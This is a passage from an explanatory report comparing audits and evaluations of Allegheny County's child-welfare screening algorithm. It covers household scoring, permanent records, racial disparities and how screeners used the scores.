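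The auditors recalculated the designers' own performance measures under different designs to see how each choice had affected performance, but declined to say whether the tool was fair. The most important measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random child whom the county later removed above a random child whom it did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

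#### One score for the whole household

The first choice was to show screeners the highest score in the household. In one of the ACLU's examples, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The call is about the youngest, but the oldest child's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group.

Larger families are more likely to have at least one high score. The tool is designed so that about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one such child (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share much of the same record, but it is still above 15%.

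Using the highest score also widened the racial gap. In the test data, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so family size did not explain the difference. The designers had measured the model's accuracy on individual children, but the county used it on households, where it often performed worse.

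Using the highest score is defensible, because county staff had to assess every child on a call even before the tool existed, and a teenager in danger deserves a visit even if the caller was worried about someone else. But screeners could have seen all three scores and judged for themselves.

#### Records that families cannot change

The second choice was to include records from the justice and mental health systems. A member of the family had been on juvenile probation in 27% of Black households and 9% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without those records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. They also found otherwise identical records that scored up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had once used public mental health services. Families who pay for private treatment would probably not appear in the data.

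Some entries never expire, so a parent who once spent a night in the county jail always counts as a risk, even if no conviction followed. At least one adult or child had a jail record in 65% of Black households and 40% of other households. Removing all the permanent entries also reduced the AUC to 0.737.

This is good evidence that the designers could have left out some contentious records with almost no loss on their own measure, but much weaker evidence that doing so would have fixed the disparity. In reports involving at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the permanent markers, the gap was still 15.6 points, about nine-tenths as large.

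The auditors questioned whether counties should use such tools at all, and did not propose a corrected model. They pointed to other changes that people affected by the system had suggested, such as better hiring and training of staff. They asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time they published.

### What screeners did with the scores

An audit of scores cannot show how people use them. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions with those the county would have made by following the tool automatically, and also studied how the screeners reasoned.

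Shortly before the paper appeared, county staff told the researchers that their dataset and some of their exclusions were wrong, and sent new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table uses the new figures, which cover reports from January 2015 to mid-2018.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
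|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

"The tool alone" means investigating every child the tool labelled high-risk. This would have added investigations of about 3,000 Black children and 1,100 white children. The county never intended to use the tool this way. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer investigations but would not have removed the disparity. The tool put 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in its highest category, for which investigation was the default. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap for the high-risk label, but the ratio is larger.

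Screeners reduced the disparity partly by discounting old or irrelevant records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a ten-year-old prison sentence had no bearing on the present. The ACLU later raised the same objection about permanent markers. But screeners had to guess which records mattered because the tool did not show them what had raised a score.

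The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners using it were right for 46.5%. In the new one, the tool was right for 48.4% and screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think they cannot tell from the data which is more accurate. A more basic problem is that the decision to investigate affects whether the county later removes a child, and so whether the prediction comes true.

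### Do the findings conflict?

| | Dare and Gambrill | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, first evaluation | ACLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | The county | The county | Nobody outside the ACLU |
| Question | Is it ethical to use the tool? | What changed after launch? | Which policy choices does the design contain? |
| Yardstick | Existing practice and ethical principles | Outcomes before the tool | The designers' measures, under other designs |
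| Data | The designers' papers | Records of about 65,000 children | Old reports, model weights and some recent scores |
| Method | Argument, issue by issue | Before-and-after statistics | Recalculating scores and retraining the model |
| Main finding | Appropriate, with conditions | Modest gains in some outcomes | Avoidable choices that burden some families |
| Recommendations | Training, monitoring, support and funding | Weigh the results against goals and costs | Reconsider using such tools |

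The findings on race seem to contradict each other. The ACLU and Cheng's team found the tool flags Black families much more often, while the county says it has reduced disparities. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) describes "striking alignment" between the second Stanford evaluation and two other studies.

Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. The critics compare the tool's advice with what screeners did, and the county compares screeners who have the tool with screeners who don't. If screeners use the advice selectively, it can make their decisions more equal even when the advice is more unequal than the decisions they would make without it. *Better Together?* reports an experiment in which access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a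 low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

The newest study of Allegheny, accepted for publication in May, supports the county. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. In an earlier version, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclosed that the last two had built the tool under contract to the county, though the county had not commissioned the study. The raw figures from Stapleton's team also show disparities narrowing, but the gap in investigations shrank by only 0.7 points. It seems fairly likely that disparities fell somewhat, but it is much less certain how much of the fall the tool caused.

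Dare and Gambrill found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. The ACLU's retrained models give grounds for one, because they rank children almost equally well but treat families with old records differently. The difference between an AUC of 0.739 and one of 0.737 is too small to guide the county's choice, so the county has to decide on other grounds whether a past jail stay should count.

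The disagreement about transparency is mostly about what the word means. Dare and Gambrill called predictive models more transparent than the alternatives because researchers can calculate their error rates. The ACLU was thinking of a parent who may not know that the score exists and cannot contest it, which could be the case even if the tool fully met Dare and Gambrill's definition.

### What each examination could not have found

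Dare and Gambrill could not have known how screeners would use the scores, or that a technical fault would make some of the first version's scores wrong. They could have noticed the problem with household scores. They wrote in their summary of the tool that screeners would see the highest score of any child on the call, but they did not treat this as an ethical issue.

The Stanford researchers compared the county with and without the tool it had bought, so they could not have discovered that a model without probation records would rank children almost as well. They also could not determine from their figures whether a parent's mental health treatment should count against the family, even if including it improved the predictions.

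The ACLU's auditors mainly recalculated scores from old records, so they could not have found that screeners cancelled out more than half of the tool's racial gap, or measured any change since 2016. Someone who read only the audit might assume that the county follows the tool's advice much more closely than it does.

None of the three assessments could establish whether children suffered less abuse and neglect, because all the records begin with somebody making a call. They also could not detect parents who avoided public mental health services for fear of a higher score. There may be few such parents, but they would not show up in the data, just as the jobseekers put off by the video stage would not.

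All three assessments relied on documents and data, and none interviewed families the county had investigated. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticises the county's own consultation on similar grounds. The county cites six community meetings about the project, but the stakeholders named in its process evaluation were staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list did not include parents the county had investigated.

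### The tool in 2026

The county still uses the tool, according to a copy of its web page from 31 October 2026. The county has also advised other places considering similar software. Some of the tool's designers have built tools for Douglas County in Colorado and Los Angeles County in California.

Allegheny County DHS continues to defend its record. Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* contrasts the effects people believe such tools have with those that studies have measured. This comparison is a fair reply to the claim that the tool has made disparities worse, but it does not answer the ACLU's objections to household scores and permanent records, which concern how the county ought to treat families.

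The software has changed since most of this research. By 2023 the county was using a third version, which again included mental health diagnoses. The second Stanford evaluation ends in March 2021, and the ACLU had the third version's weights but not the data needed to test it. The county's page summarises the ethical analysis and the first Stanford evaluation without naming the version now in use, so a parent reading it could not tell that both examined the original version.
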